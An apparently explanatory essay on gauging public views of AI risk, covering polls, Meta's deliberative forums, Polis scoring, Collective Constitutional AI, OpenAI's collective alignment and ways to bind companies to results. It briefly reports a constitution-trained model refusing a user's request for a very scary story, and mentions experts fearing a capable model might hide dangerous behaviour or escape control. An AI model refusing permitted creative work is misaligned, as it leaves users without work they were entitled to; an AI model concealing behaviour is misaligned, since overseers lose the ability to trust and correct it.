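In an October 2026 poll for ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% of Americans said the growth of AI carried a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Far more saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%). In a May 2023 Quinnipiac University poll, 54% said AI would threaten humanity and 31% said it would help, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023). These results don't show that Americans have become less worried, because the polls offered different answers and something can threaten humanity without killing everyone.

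The meaning of "high risk" is also unclear. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might call it high, because that is an enormous chance of everybody dying, while someone else with the same estimate might call it low, because extinction probably won't happen.

Asking for numbers creates other problems, even when the respondents are specialists. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues asked one group for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median answer was 5%. They asked another group for the probability that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the second probability should not be higher than the first. The more specific question probably helped people imagine how it would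 happen.

The public can also misjudge risks because of how organisers present the numbers. In 1997 the psychologist Kimihiko Yamagishi found that people rated a cause of death as riskier when it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when it killed 24.14 out of 100. The second is nearly twice as deadly, but 1,286 sounds like a lot of people. An organiser would probably get different answers by describing a risk as a one-in-100,000 chance of killing everyone than by describing the same risk as an expected toll of 80,000 deaths.

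The period matters as well. A risk of 0.1% a year comes to about 4.9% over 50 years. Similarly, if each new model carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, ten models carry a combined risk of about 9.6%:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096

A company that asked about one model at a time might get ten approvals for a total risk that people would have refused.

None of the polls described here asked what chance of catastrophe people would accept in return for the benefits of AI. Asking "What chance of extinction would you accept?" would not work well, because many people would say zero, an answer that doesn't require them to give anything up. Offering a list of chances isn't much better, since people may assume the middle of the list is a reasonable answer.

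A pollster could instead divide 1,000 people at random into five groups. Everyone would read the same description of a model and its benefits, but the stated chance of catastrophe would be 1 in 10 for one group, 1 in 100 for another, and so on down to 1 in 100,000. Each person would say only whether the company should release the model. If support rose steadily as the chance fell, the pollster could estimate where a majority begins to accept the risk. If support was about the same at 1 in 100 as at 1 in 100,000, people would be reacting to the idea of extinction rather than the size of the risk. In that case, the company should not quote any number as the public's limit. With 200 people in each group, the margin of error would be about seven points, so the pollster could detect only large differences.

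### What a decision-maker can learn from a poll

The polls are good evidence that Americans lean towards caution. This preference has appeared for several years, among supporters of both parties and across many question wordings. A company that claims the public supports moving faster would have to account for these results.

Polls are much less useful for deciding what to do about a particular model, because many respondents know little about the technology. In a March 2026 telephone poll of 1,397 American adults, 27% said they had never used AI tools (Quinnipiac University, 2026). In the same poll, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier (Birnbaum, 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). That is an important finding about how people feel, but it doesn't show whether they would want OpenAI to release a model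 with the safeguards that Astra had, because they haven't heard what those safeguards are.

Pollsters can measure how firm an opinion is by splitting a sample randomly in half and wording the question differently for each half. With 500 people in each half, a difference of more than about six points is unlikely to be due to chance. If support for a pause fell by 20 points when the question mentioned delayed medical treatments, a company would know that many people had not yet weighed a pause against those delays, but not what they would conclude if they did.

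### A deliberative poll, step by step

James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, runs deliberative polls to find out what people think after they have had a chance to consider a subject. Meta's October 2023 forum on AI chatbots is a good example because *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports its results in detail.

YouGov first surveyed 16,344 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 5,476 of them were interested in joining an online discussion. The organisers invited 3,974 of them and put the other 1,502 in a control group, which would answer the same surveys without seeing the briefing or taking part in the discussion.

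Participants then received a briefing on 38 proposals about how chatbots should behave, such as one on whether a chatbot should use someone's past conversations without telling them. The briefing gave background on each proposal and arguments for and against it. The organisers also showed video versions during the event.

The discussions took place over a weekend, and each country met separately in its own language. Participants talked by video in 166 groups of about ten. Software managed the speaking queue, encouraged quiet people to join in, intervened when someone was uncivil and moved the group from one proposal to the next. Near the end of each discussion, the group agreed on questions for a panel of experts with competing views, who answered them in a session for all the groups. Participants then returned to their small groups for the next topic.

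After the weekend, 1,545 participants and 1,108 members of the control group answered the second survey. The control group is necessary because people can change their minds without any deliberation, for example because of the news or because the first survey made them think. The organisers therefore subtract one change from the other:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before)

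A control group can change the conclusion. On a scale from 0 to 10, support for making chatbots as humanlike as possible without telling the user fell by 0.69 points among German participants who deliberated, but it also fell by 0.50 points in the control group. The remaining difference of 0.19 could easily be chance. Without the control group, the drop would have looked like a clear effect of deliberation.

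The control group is also an imperfect match for the participants. Only 39% of the people invited to the event took part, while 74% of the control group finished, so the participants may have been keener or had more free time. In Germany, the two groups already differed significantly on 13 of 36 proposals before the event, when chance alone would produce about two. Subtracting the control group's change removes a fixed gap between the groups, but it does not correct the comparison if keener people would have changed their minds differently even without the event.

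### What changed in Meta's forums

The largest effect in each country concerned personal data or the sources that chatbots use. The table gives changes on the 0-to-10 scale.

| Country | Proposal | Participants | Control group | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user does not know | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | Chatbots should take information mainly from the user's national organisations | +0.48 | −0.53 | +1.01 |
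| Spain | Chatbots should use past conversations if the user knows and can delete them | +0.83 | −0.16 | +0.99 |
| United States | Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user does not know | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

Among American participants, opposition to the secret use of conversations rose from 36% to 52%. Support for having a chatbot remind users with every reply that it is a machine fell from 34% to 19% in the United States and from 22% to 6% in Spain, while support for occasional reminders rose.

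Most opinions changed much less. Chang and colleagues compared participants with the control group on 36 proposals and found a statistically significant effect on eleven in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. If deliberation had no effect and the proposals were unrelated, four or more significant results would occur by chance about one time in ten. The evidence that the weekend changed American opinion is therefore fairly weak overall, though the result on the secret use of conversations is stronger than most.

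Stanford's lab argues that unchanged opinions are also valuable, because participants have kept them after hearing the counterarguments. This is reasonable when individuals keep their views, but an average can also stay the same because equal numbers of people moved in opposite directions. Organisers should therefore report how many people changed their minds as well as the change in the average.

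Meta's forums on the metaverse in 2022 and on AI agents in 2024 used the same basic method. The 2024 forum had 887 participants and a control group of 1,033. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) treats it as five separate deliberations, one for each country, so each had only about 177 participants on average.

In the industry-wide forum of November 2025, participants were happy for AI agents to do repetitive, low-risk tasks but cautious about medical and financial ones, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. They became more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as having to approve an action before the agent completed it. They also wanted agents to ask about their culture and adapt to it. Meta adds that they did not want agents to guess it from their location or language. The lab's summary does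 not give the number of people who changed their minds. Alice Siu, the lab's associate director, said more companies would join another forum in 2026.

None of these forums asked about catastrophic risk, but the answers about safeguards suggest a useful way to do it. Someone who objects to the release of a dangerous model might change their mind if outsiders test it first, so a company would learn more by asking which conditions matter to people than by counting objections.

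### Whether Americans became more positive by learning

In the 2023 forum, the share of participants who thought that AI had a positive impact rose from 49.8% to 54.4% in the United States, and by 4.1 points in Brazil, 4.6 in Germany and 8.8 in Spain. All four increases were statistically significant. In Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, Siu said that the change showed "the value of informed discussion". A sceptic would point out that Meta, which sponsored the forum and chose the countries, makes AI chatbots.

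Meta shared control of the briefing. Outsiders help to prepare the materials for its forums, and in 2023 an advisory committee also vetted those materials and supplied many of the experts who answered questions. The vetters for the industry-wide forum included the Collective Intelligence Project, the Center for Democracy and Technology (a digital-rights campaign group) and academics from two Indian universities.

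Some of the answers also don't look like the result of advertising, which would hardly teach participants that chatbots repeat the biases in their training data. The share of Americans who agreed with this statement rose from 57% to 69%, a much larger increase than the one in positive views.

However, the evidence that learning made people more positive is weak. The share of the Americans who correctly answered a question about what data language models are trained on rose only from 20% before the forum to 24% after. Germans improved most on this question, by nearly 14 points, while Spaniards gained 8, yet Germans' view of AI improved only about half as much as Spaniards' did. If knowledge were the main cause, views should have improved more in the countries that learned more, though four countries are too few to settle this.

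Another possible cause is that more people had tried the technology. Between the surveys, the share of American participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 60% to 71%, an increase of about 46 people out of 393. The number with positive views rose by only about 18, so the change could be explained entirely by some of the new users enjoying the experience. Using a chatbot does teach people something, but mostly whether it is convenient, which has little to do with whether a future model could escape human control.

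The control group can't settle this, because the published comparison covers the policy proposals but not the question about AI's impact. Even a comparison on that question would show only whether the forum as a whole made people more positive, without separating the effect of the briefing from that of the discussions, the experts or enjoying two days as Meta's guests.

The choice of subject may have mattered more than any bias in the briefing. Participants spent a weekend considering how to design a good chatbot. The briefing could have been accurate and balanced on all 38 proposals and still left out the strongest objections to AI, because those objections were not about how chatbots should behave. A committee that checks a briefing for balance may not notice what is missing from the agenda. The finding therefore shows neither that informed people worry less about frontier AI nor that Meta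 manipulated anyone.

An experiment could separate the explanations. Organisers could randomly assign participants to read a briefing by the sponsor's chosen authors, read one by the sponsor's critics, or try a chatbot without a briefing. If all three groups became more positive by the same amount, the sponsor's text would not be the cause. Each group would need about 900 people to bring the margin of error on the difference between two groups down to 4.6 points, the size of the American change, although comparing each person's answers before and after would reduce that number.

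### Briefing people when experts disagree

A briefing on frontier AI cannot give a single figure for the chance of catastrophe, because experts' estimates differ by large factors. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecaster with a strong record of accurate predictions put it at 0.38%. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly converged.

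Averaging experts' estimates can produce a number that none of them believes. If half the experts say 0.1% and half say 10%, the average is about 5%, which hides the fact that one half must be badly wrong. If organisers instead invite one worried expert and one unworried expert, participants may assume that experts are equally divided. A fair briefing would show the whole range of estimates, how many experts hold each view, and why they disagree. For example, one expert may expect companies to notice dangerous behaviour in time, and another may expect a capable model to hide it.

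The range depends on who counts as an expert. In the Pew surveys that Stanford HAI reports, 73% of AI experts thought AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs, compared with 23% of the American public. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. Pew counted as experts people who had written for or presented at AI conferences and whose work related to AI. They know the technology well, but many also make a living from it. Recruiting only from groups that campaign against AI would create the opposite problem. Organisers should publish their rule for choosing experts, include people who study accidents, security and government as well as AI, and let each side nominate its own speakers.

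The sponsor should not have final approval of the briefing. An independent editor could ask the most worried and least worried experts to write their best case at the same length, then have each side mark factual errors in the other's work. The editor would note in the briefing any facts they could not agree on. The company could supply information and correct mistakes, but every change it requested would be public. In the industry-wide forum, some of the people who vetted the briefing also answered participants' questions. They knew the material well but had already accepted it as balanced, so participants would also benefit from hearing from someone who had not worked on it.

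Risk figures should all have the same denominator. "About 4 in 1,000" and "30 in 1,000" are easier to compare than 0.38% and 3%. Participants should also see both the risk from the decision they are asked about and the total risk if the company makes similar decisions every year.

Deciding how much to say about the future is harder. In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber published experiments on whether people think extinction is far worse than a disaster that kills almost everyone. Most did not, but most did when they were told to assume that humanity would otherwise have a very long and good future. Someone worried about AI would say that the briefing should include this information, because extinction would destroy that future. Someone eager to build AI might reply that AI is what would make the future so good. Organisers can't avoid the problem by leaving the future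 out, because that also affects the answers. They could give everyone both arguments and measure separately how much each one changes people's minds.

Participants do not have to work out which experts are right to say what a company should do if the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10. They can also say what it should do if half the experts believe the chance is 1 in 1,000 and half believe it is 1 in 10. Some people would average the two and treat the risk as about 1 in 20, while others would act as if the more worried experts were right. That choice is a value judgment, so it is a good question for the public.

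A company could exploit conditional answers by waiting for the results and then adopting whichever estimate permits the release it wants. The organisers should therefore decide before participants vote who will supply the estimate.

Participants' ratings are not enough to show that a briefing was fair. In 2023, participants in every country gave the small-group discussions more than 8 out of 10, but people can enjoy an event without noticing what it left out. A better check would be to show the finished briefing to experts on each side before the event and ask whether they would accept the result of a vote based on it, even if their side lost.

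## Turning many answers into guidance for a company

Before a company can act on a thousand separate answers, somebody has to turn them into a rule, such as a principle for training a model or a limit on the risk the company may take. Participants rarely see the choices this involves, including which answers to discard, which to treat as the same, and how much support a proposal needs. Suppose 60 people in 100 mildly favour a proposal and 40 strongly oppose it. The proposal passes if the organisers require a simple majority, but fails if they require two-thirds. It may also fail if they average people's ratings, because the 40 feel more strongly.

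### How Polis looks for common ground

The voting site Polis tries to find statements that opposing groups both support, rather than those that win the most votes overall. Participants write statements of under 140 characters, and the software shows them semi-randomly to other participants, according to *Polis*, a page by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind the site. Each person agrees, disagrees or passes.

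The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It might record agreement as 1, a pass as 0 and disagreement as −1. Few people see every statement, so the table has many gaps, and the software fills them with estimates.

It then uses principal component analysis to find the patterns that account for most of the differences in how people voted. For example, if people who agree with one statement nearly always disagree with another, a person's position on a single line can represent both votes. Two such lines make a map, on which people who voted alike are close together.

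Next, the software divides the map into opinion groups. It picks a starting centre for each group, then repeatedly assigns everyone to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the middle of its members until the groups stop changing. Participants don't choose their group, and their age, country and religion play no direct part.

Finally, the software scores each statement by estimating the share of each group that agrees with it and multiplying these shares together:

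score = product over all groups of (agrees + 1) ÷ (votes + 2)

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the added numbers set a group's share at one half before anyone votes and keep the software from dividing by zero. They also stop one or two early votes from producing a share of 0% or 100%.

Suppose 150 people vote on two statements, and each statement wins 110 votes.

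| Statement | All voters | Group A | Group B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 110 of 150 | 80 of 100 | 30 of 50 | 81/102 × 31/52 = 0.47 |
| Second | 110 of 150 | 70 of 100 | 40 of 50 | 71/102 × 41/52 = 0.55 |

In an ordinary vote the statements would tie. On Polis the second ranks higher, because group B likes it much more and group A likes it only a little less. Group B has half as many members as group A but the same influence on the score, so the majority can't simply outvote it.

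The result depends heavily on how the software groups people, as the Computational Democracy Project acknowledges. If it had put all 150 people in one group, the statements would have tied again. A minority also gets this protection only if the software identifies it as a group. Ten people who share a strong objection but otherwise vote like everyone else will probably be scattered across the map.

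Instead of multiplying, Remesh, the platform behind the Global Dialogues, scores a statement by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. Suppose 95% of one group and 60% of the other support one statement, while 72% and 74% support a second. Ignoring the small additions, the first wins on Polis, by 0.57 to 0.53, but the second wins on Remesh, by 72% to 60%. Either method is defensible, but participants could not tell that the choice of method had decided the result.

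### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write a constitution for an AI model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the whole process, including most of the judgments it required.

They recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company, aiming to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They accepted only people who had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it, because pilots without this filter had attracted more spam. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But people who had only heard of ChatGPT would not have passed the filter, so the participants were probably more interested in AI than most Americans.

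The researchers started the vote with 21 statements of their own, seven inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add one. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person. The researchers then removed duplicate, hateful, irrelevant and nonsensical statements, which left 275. They also removed requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as asking the AI to report illegal activity.

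To decide how many public statements to keep, the researchers counted the distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, found 95, and took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 ideas. This produced a cut-off score of 0.723. The software had found two opinion groups, so a statement needed the support of about 85% of each to reach that score. A statement that 80% of each group supported would score only 0.64 and be left out. The researchers wanted two constitutions of similar length so that they could compare the models fairly and reduce the chance of training going wrong. Those are good reasons in an experiment, but the method made the length of Anthropic's document determine how much agreement a public statement needed.

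The groups disagreed about the statements that AI should put the common good before individual rights and that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither statement reached the cut-off, so the public constitution did not settle which should come first. A model still has to respond when a user's wishes conflict with other people's interests. If the public's rules don't cover the conflict, the company's other training choices will determine how it responds.

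The researchers also merged similar statements, reducing ten about objectivity to four, and reworded them for training. Merging kept repeated ideas from getting extra weight, but it also removed a sign of how many people had thought of them unprompted. Three statements that AI should not control or rule humans became an instruction to choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans". The participants had proposed a limit on what AI may do, but the instruction is a way of choosing between two pieces of text. A model could always write respectfully about human authority while companies gave it more and more control over their operations.

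The finished constitution had 75 principles. About half of its ideas overlapped with the constitution Anthropic had at the time (the company published a much longer successor in January 2026). The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. It also tended to describe good behaviour, while Anthropic's more often described behaviour to avoid. Anthropic's version had more than a dozen principles about an AI's desire for power, its self-interest and its danger to humanity, and the public's had only a few. The researchers had merged similar public statements but left the repetition in Anthropic's version, so this difference doesn't show that the public cared less about these dangers.

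To train a model on a constitution, developers have an AI compare pairs of answers against the principles and use its choices as feedback. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the data and the number of training steps.

| Test | Model with public constitution | Model with Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and language understanding | 72.3% | 72.4% |
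| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, from human comparisons | 6 (± 9.1) | 8 (± 9.2) |
| Harmlessness, from human comparisons | 0 (± 8.9) | 22 (± 8.9) |

The last two rows use Elo ratings, a scale from chess. A gap of 22 points means the higher-rated model would win about 53% of comparisons, so raters found the model with Anthropic's constitution only slightly more harmless. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including age, disability and religion.

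The researchers also asked both models questions from American opinion surveys and compared their answers with those of people across the political spectrum. The public's model, trained on principles that Americans chose, matched every political group less well than the other model did, by two or three percentage points. The researchers think this happened because it had learned to be impartial and so declined to give an opinion more often. People who want a neutral assistant should expect this result, but it also shows that "reflecting the public" can mean following the public's rules or giving answers that match its opinions, and that these can conflict.

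The participants probably did not intend some of the effects. They had approved a principle that favoured the least scary response, and the model refused when a user asked for a very scary story. Those who voted for the principle may have been thinking of threats rather than fiction. The researchers say they could have shown participants examples of a model's behaviour, which might have exposed the ambiguity before training.

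The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* calls the exercise a success. The exercise showed that a company can replace its own principles with the public's with almost no loss in performance. It is less clear whether the model followed those principles, because the researchers had no direct measure of this and chose many of their example prompts to bring out differences between the models. They also warn that their method did not cover decisions about how a company is run or governed, and that treating it as wholly suitable for those decisions could do harm.

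### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI already had a Model Spec when it consulted the public in 2025, so it used the answers to look for places where participants disagreed with it. About a third of the participants lived in the United States. All of them had to be able to read English, but they could explain their answers in their own language.

OpenAI chose prompts on which reasonable people might disagree and used AI to write candidate answers from different points of view. Participants ranked these answers and could write criteria for a good answer. Unlike participants in the Polis vote, they could not propose new subjects, so they could influence the Spec only on subjects OpenAI had selected.

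Since nobody had ranked the answers using the Spec, OpenAI built a "Model Spec Ranker", an AI model that ranked the same answers according to it. People agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time. Agreement was especially high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

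The 80% figure measures agreement between the participants and a ranker that applied the Model Spec, not approval of the Spec itself, which the participants never read. If OpenAI counted pairs of answers, which is a common way to compare rankings, guessing would produce 50% agreement. The ranker also had to interpret vague passages in the Spec, and it had learned from data about human preferences in earlier training. If it favoured answers that people generally like, it would agree with the participants even where the Spec gave no guidance. Running the ranker with an empty Spec, or with a different company's, would test this. If agreement stayed close to 80%, the figure would be very weak evidence about OpenAI's document.

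OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec. In the automated method, an AI model read the rankings and explanations, suggested new wording, and used the ranker to test whether the wording brought the Spec closer to people's preferences. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read millions of people's answers, so a much larger consultation would have to rely more on the automated method.

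OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals against safety policy, product plans and practical limits. OpenAI says it adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected some because they conflicted with its principles or were not feasible. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), an AI vendor's summary of the announcement, describes three of these decisions.

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
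| Make clear that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, party or politician | Adopted, as long as the content doesn't exploit the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them | Clarified the existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people | Not adopted | Risk of political targeting of individuals on a large scale |
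| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Postponed | In line with OpenAI's earlier intentions, but needs more research and safeguards |

The adopted change clarified a rule OpenAI already had, while the other two had considerable public support and would have changed more of what the model did. OpenAI had a good reason for refusing tailored political content, even though this pattern could make the consultation look pointless. The danger came from the combined effect of many messages, and participants judged each answer in isolation. They could tell whether one persuasive message was a helpful reply to one user, but they could not see what would happen if a campaign sent ten million different messages, each written for its recipient.

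With most catastrophic risks, each step may look harmless by itself, whether it is a single answer about laboratory technique or a small increase in an agent's freedom to act.

OpenAI acknowledges that participants didn't weigh conflicting principles, that the sample was small, and that it never showed participants the final proposals to check that it had understood their answers. It could easily have sent each proposal back to the people whose answers had prompted it and asked whether this was what they meant. OpenAI also acknowledges that so many automated steps may not provide enough legitimacy, because people find them hard to interpret. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, also from OpenAI, still presents collective alignment as a way to help "keep humanity in control" of how people use AI and how it behaves.

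### What a short summary leaves out

In January 2026 OpenAI researchers published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which added a dataset of the criteria the participants had used to judge answers. For each prompt, participants rated six criteria supplied by the researchers, from −10 for something the model should avoid to +10 for something it should do. They could also write and rate their own. After AI classifiers filtered out unusable material, about 15,000 criteria remained for 986 prompts.

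The dataset has a full version, with about 15 criteria per prompt, and a core version, with at most four. The researchers produced the core version by using language models, with human review, to merge similar criteria and pick the highest-rated ones that did not conflict. Comparing the two versions shows what this kind of summary removes.

One prompt was about the economic advantages of polygyny, marriage between one man and several women, in rural Senegal. In the full version, some participants wanted the answer to explain the Islamic context, and others wanted no religious or moral commentary unless the user asked for it. One criterion was to point out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women. In the core version, the criteria were a neutral tone, cited facts, simple analogies, and a mention of gender equality, which replaced the criticism of patriarchal power. The core version omits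 the Islamic context and the disagreement about whether to include it. It keeps the request for analogies, presumably because nobody objected to it.

Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among the participants, and that any way of combining such varied criteria into one score is "inherently biased". Their formula for the full version multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. This lets one enthusiast count as much as 16 people with moderate views. If one person writes a criterion and is the only one to rate it, a rating of 10 gives it a score of 10. A criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average gets the same score, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. A square root would have doubled the second score to 20, and the researchers do not claim that their choice is the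 best one.

The researchers tested the scores on 982 people, 297 of whom had not taken part before. When one answer scored higher than another, individual participants preferred it a little over 60% of the time. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings into a single order for each prompt, the scores matched that order on about 75% of pairs. Much of the improvement probably comes from averaging, which removes differences between people. A company that reported only the 75% figure would make its participants look more united than they were.

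### Language models as mediators

In a 2024 experiment published in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind used language models to help people reach agreement. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a political question. One language model drafted many group statements, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The software combined the predicted rankings, as in an election, and showed the group the winner. Members then wrote criticisms, and the first model produced a revised statement.

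Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Members' views also moved closer together. The revised statements gave weight to dissenters' written views, so the model was not just restating the majority's opinion. An online citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample produced similar results.

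This is encouraging evidence that software could help with discussion in groups too large for human mediators. But participants chose the statement they liked better, and people may like a statement because it is well written or because it avoids the difficult point. The system also did not check facts, so on an unfamiliar subject such as loss of control over AI, a group could agree on a clear, fair-sounding statement based on a mistake.

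An earlier experiment at the same laboratory suggests a way to check whether a model uses everyone's answers. In 2022, Michiel Bakker and colleagues secretly left out some members' opinions when the model wrote a group statement. Those members were more likely to disagree with the statement, which showed that individual contributions affected it. A company could run the same test on its own summaries. If leaving out everyone from one country didn't change the summary, the model probably hadn't been using their answers.

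There is also evidence that language models can make opinion look more uniform than it is. Peter Park, Philipp Schoenegger and Chongyang Zhu repeatedly asked GPT-3.5 the questions from 14 psychology studies, treating its answers as if they came from a sample of people. They could not properly analyse six of the studies because the model gave almost the same answer every time, even on some moral questions where people differ. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and answering a survey is a different task from summarising other people's answers. Still, the result is a reason not to use a model to predict the views of people who did not take part, and to test whether it preserves unusual views when it summarises the answers of those who did.

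A summary can contain several statements. In *Generative Social Choice*, Sara Fish and colleagues used a language model to write a short list of statements, chosen so that any large enough group with a common view would have a statement of its own. They tried this with Americans' opinions on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, and most participants felt that the list represented them well. A company would find five statements harder to follow than one, but it could see where people disagreed and would have to explain which views it had decided against.

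### What happens to a question about risk

These methods work best when people want compatible things, as most participants in Collective Constitutional AI did. A question about catastrophic risk is harder because some people may reject any risk to humanity's survival, however small the risk or large the benefit. A software setting may determine whether a company hears from them.

Suppose 1,000 people vote on Polis on whether a company may release a model with a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing extinction. Nine hundred agree, and 100 would reject any such risk. If the software finds two groups of 500, with 50 objectors in each, the statement scores 0.81, well above the cut-off for the public constitution. If it instead puts the objectors in a third group of their own, the score falls to 0.01. The same votes can therefore give the objectors almost no influence or a veto, depending on how the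 software groups them.

The first result is more likely if most of the other statements are about how chatbots should behave, because the software groups people by the disagreements that account for most of the votes. Organisers could make the objectors a separate group by grouping people by their answers on risk, but this would give a tenth of the participants a veto. That may be right when everyone's life is at stake, but it is a political decision that the organisers should make openly.

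Averages can hide the same people. On CoVal's scale, if 90 people rate a release at +5 and 10 people rate it at −10, the average is +3.5, which looks like mild approval. The 10 people can't rate it below −10, even if they consider it an unforgivable wrong. A language model writing a common statement might propose that companies "proceed only with strong safeguards". This would have wide support because it leaves open how strong the safeguards must be, so someone who would accept a chance of 1 in 1,000 could agree to it, and so could someone who thinks no safeguard will ever be strong enough.

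Asking people for the highest chance they would accept creates further problems. If 999 people answer one in a million and one person answers 1 in 10, the average is about 1 in 9,900, roughly a hundred times the limit almost everybody gave. The median (the middle answer) is still one in a million, but it would also be one in a million if 499 of the 1,000 people had answered zero.

A company should publish the whole distribution of answers and report separately how many people would refuse any level of risk, however small. In an experiment that shows different people different levels of risk, the share who refuse the smallest one gives a rough upper limit on this group. Follow-up questions would help separate people who distrust the company or doubt its estimate from people who believe nobody has the right to take such a risk.

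The company would still have to decide how many objectors are enough to stop a release. Participants could help set this threshold before they vote on any particular model, when they don't yet know whether they will be in the minority.

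## Committing the company to act on the result

The company should decide before the consultation begins how it will act on the guidance organisers draw from people's answers. If it waits for the results, it can follow the ones it likes and call the rest advisory.

The weakest promise a company can make is to publish the results. In increasing order of strength, it can also promise to reply to them in writing, to adopt each recommendation or explain why not, to give a public body the power to veto or delay its plans, or to hand over the decision.

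### Five degrees of commitment

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) defines a scale called the Democracy Levels, which measures how much of a decision an organisation has handed over. The idea comes partly from the levels engineers use to grade self-driving cars by how far control has passed from the driver to the software.

| Level | What the public process does | Who has the last word |
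|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The company |
| L1 | Informs the decision, when the company chooses to ask and on a question the company sets | The company |
| L2 | Writes a complete decision, which takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it under rules fixed beforehand | The company, within those rules |
| L3 | Makes a binding decision | The public process, unless the decision is unworkable or illegal |
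| L4 | Makes binding decisions, and starts automatically when a set condition arises | The public process |
| L5 | Also decides when and how such processes take place | The public process |

A company can be at different levels for different subjects, such as L2 for releasing models and L4 for its model constitution.

Publishing the results costs little money, but it gives critics numbers to quote. If 70% of participants opposed a release, journalists would bring it up at later launches. A company can withhold the results of a survey that nobody knew about, so it should announce the questions, the sample and a publication date before the first interview, which would make a missing report an obvious breach. It also helps if someone outside the company holds the results, as Stanford's lab does for Meta's forums. But publication alone leaves a company at L0, because the company can release a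 report that none of its decision-makers has read.

A written reply brings the company to L1 if the results inform its decision. Before Meta's metaverse forum, Harris (2022) promised in *Improving People's Experiences Through Community Forums* that Meta would publish the results with a response and an explanation of any actions, though he called the participants' recommendations "non-binding". OpenAI made a similar promise as the committed audience of the 2023 vote. A reply takes staff time and commits the company to a position that it may have to defend later. An empty reply is harder to prove than a missing one. When Meta released the results of its first forum on generative AI, Broxmeyer wrote in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that its teams had been "reviewing these findings". This response didn't tell participants whether anything would change.

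Under "adopt or explain", the company must respond to each recommendation separately. This reaches L2 if participants write text that the company can use as it stands and the company has fixed its grounds for refusal in advance. The company will then sometimes have to adopt a rule it dislikes because none of the agreed grounds applies. Breaches are easy to find if the company publishes its action or reason beside each recommendation. A blank entry or a reason outside the agreed grounds is a breach. Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI at L1 at most, but think it could have reached L2 if Anthropic had decided beforehand how it would merge, reword, and accept or reject the public's principles.

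At L2 the company keeps the veto. A stronger commitment gives it to the public, for instance by letting a panel chosen by lottery stop a release. On the Democracy Levels this would be a binding decision (L3) on a narrow question, since the panel could reject a release but not design an alternative. A power to delay a release is milder, because the company can go ahead when the delay ends. Either power could reduce the company's sales and its lead over competitors, but OpenAI and Anthropic both voluntarily accepted delays in 2026.

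Outsiders can see when a company defies a veto by releasing a model, but they cannot see when it starts a training run. OpenAI announced its October restart 22 days after it happened. To enforce a veto over training, the panel would therefore need advance notice and an inspector inside the company.

The company gives up the most when it hands over the decision, because it may have to carry out something it considers a mistake. It can limit this risk by making the result binding for only two years, or until a model passes a particular benchmark, as Ovadya and colleagues suggest. At L4 it also gives up the choice of when to consult the public. For example, the process might start whenever the company prepares to deploy a new model. A breach would be obvious if the decision were precise, such as a rule against releasing a model before two named outside teams have published their tests.

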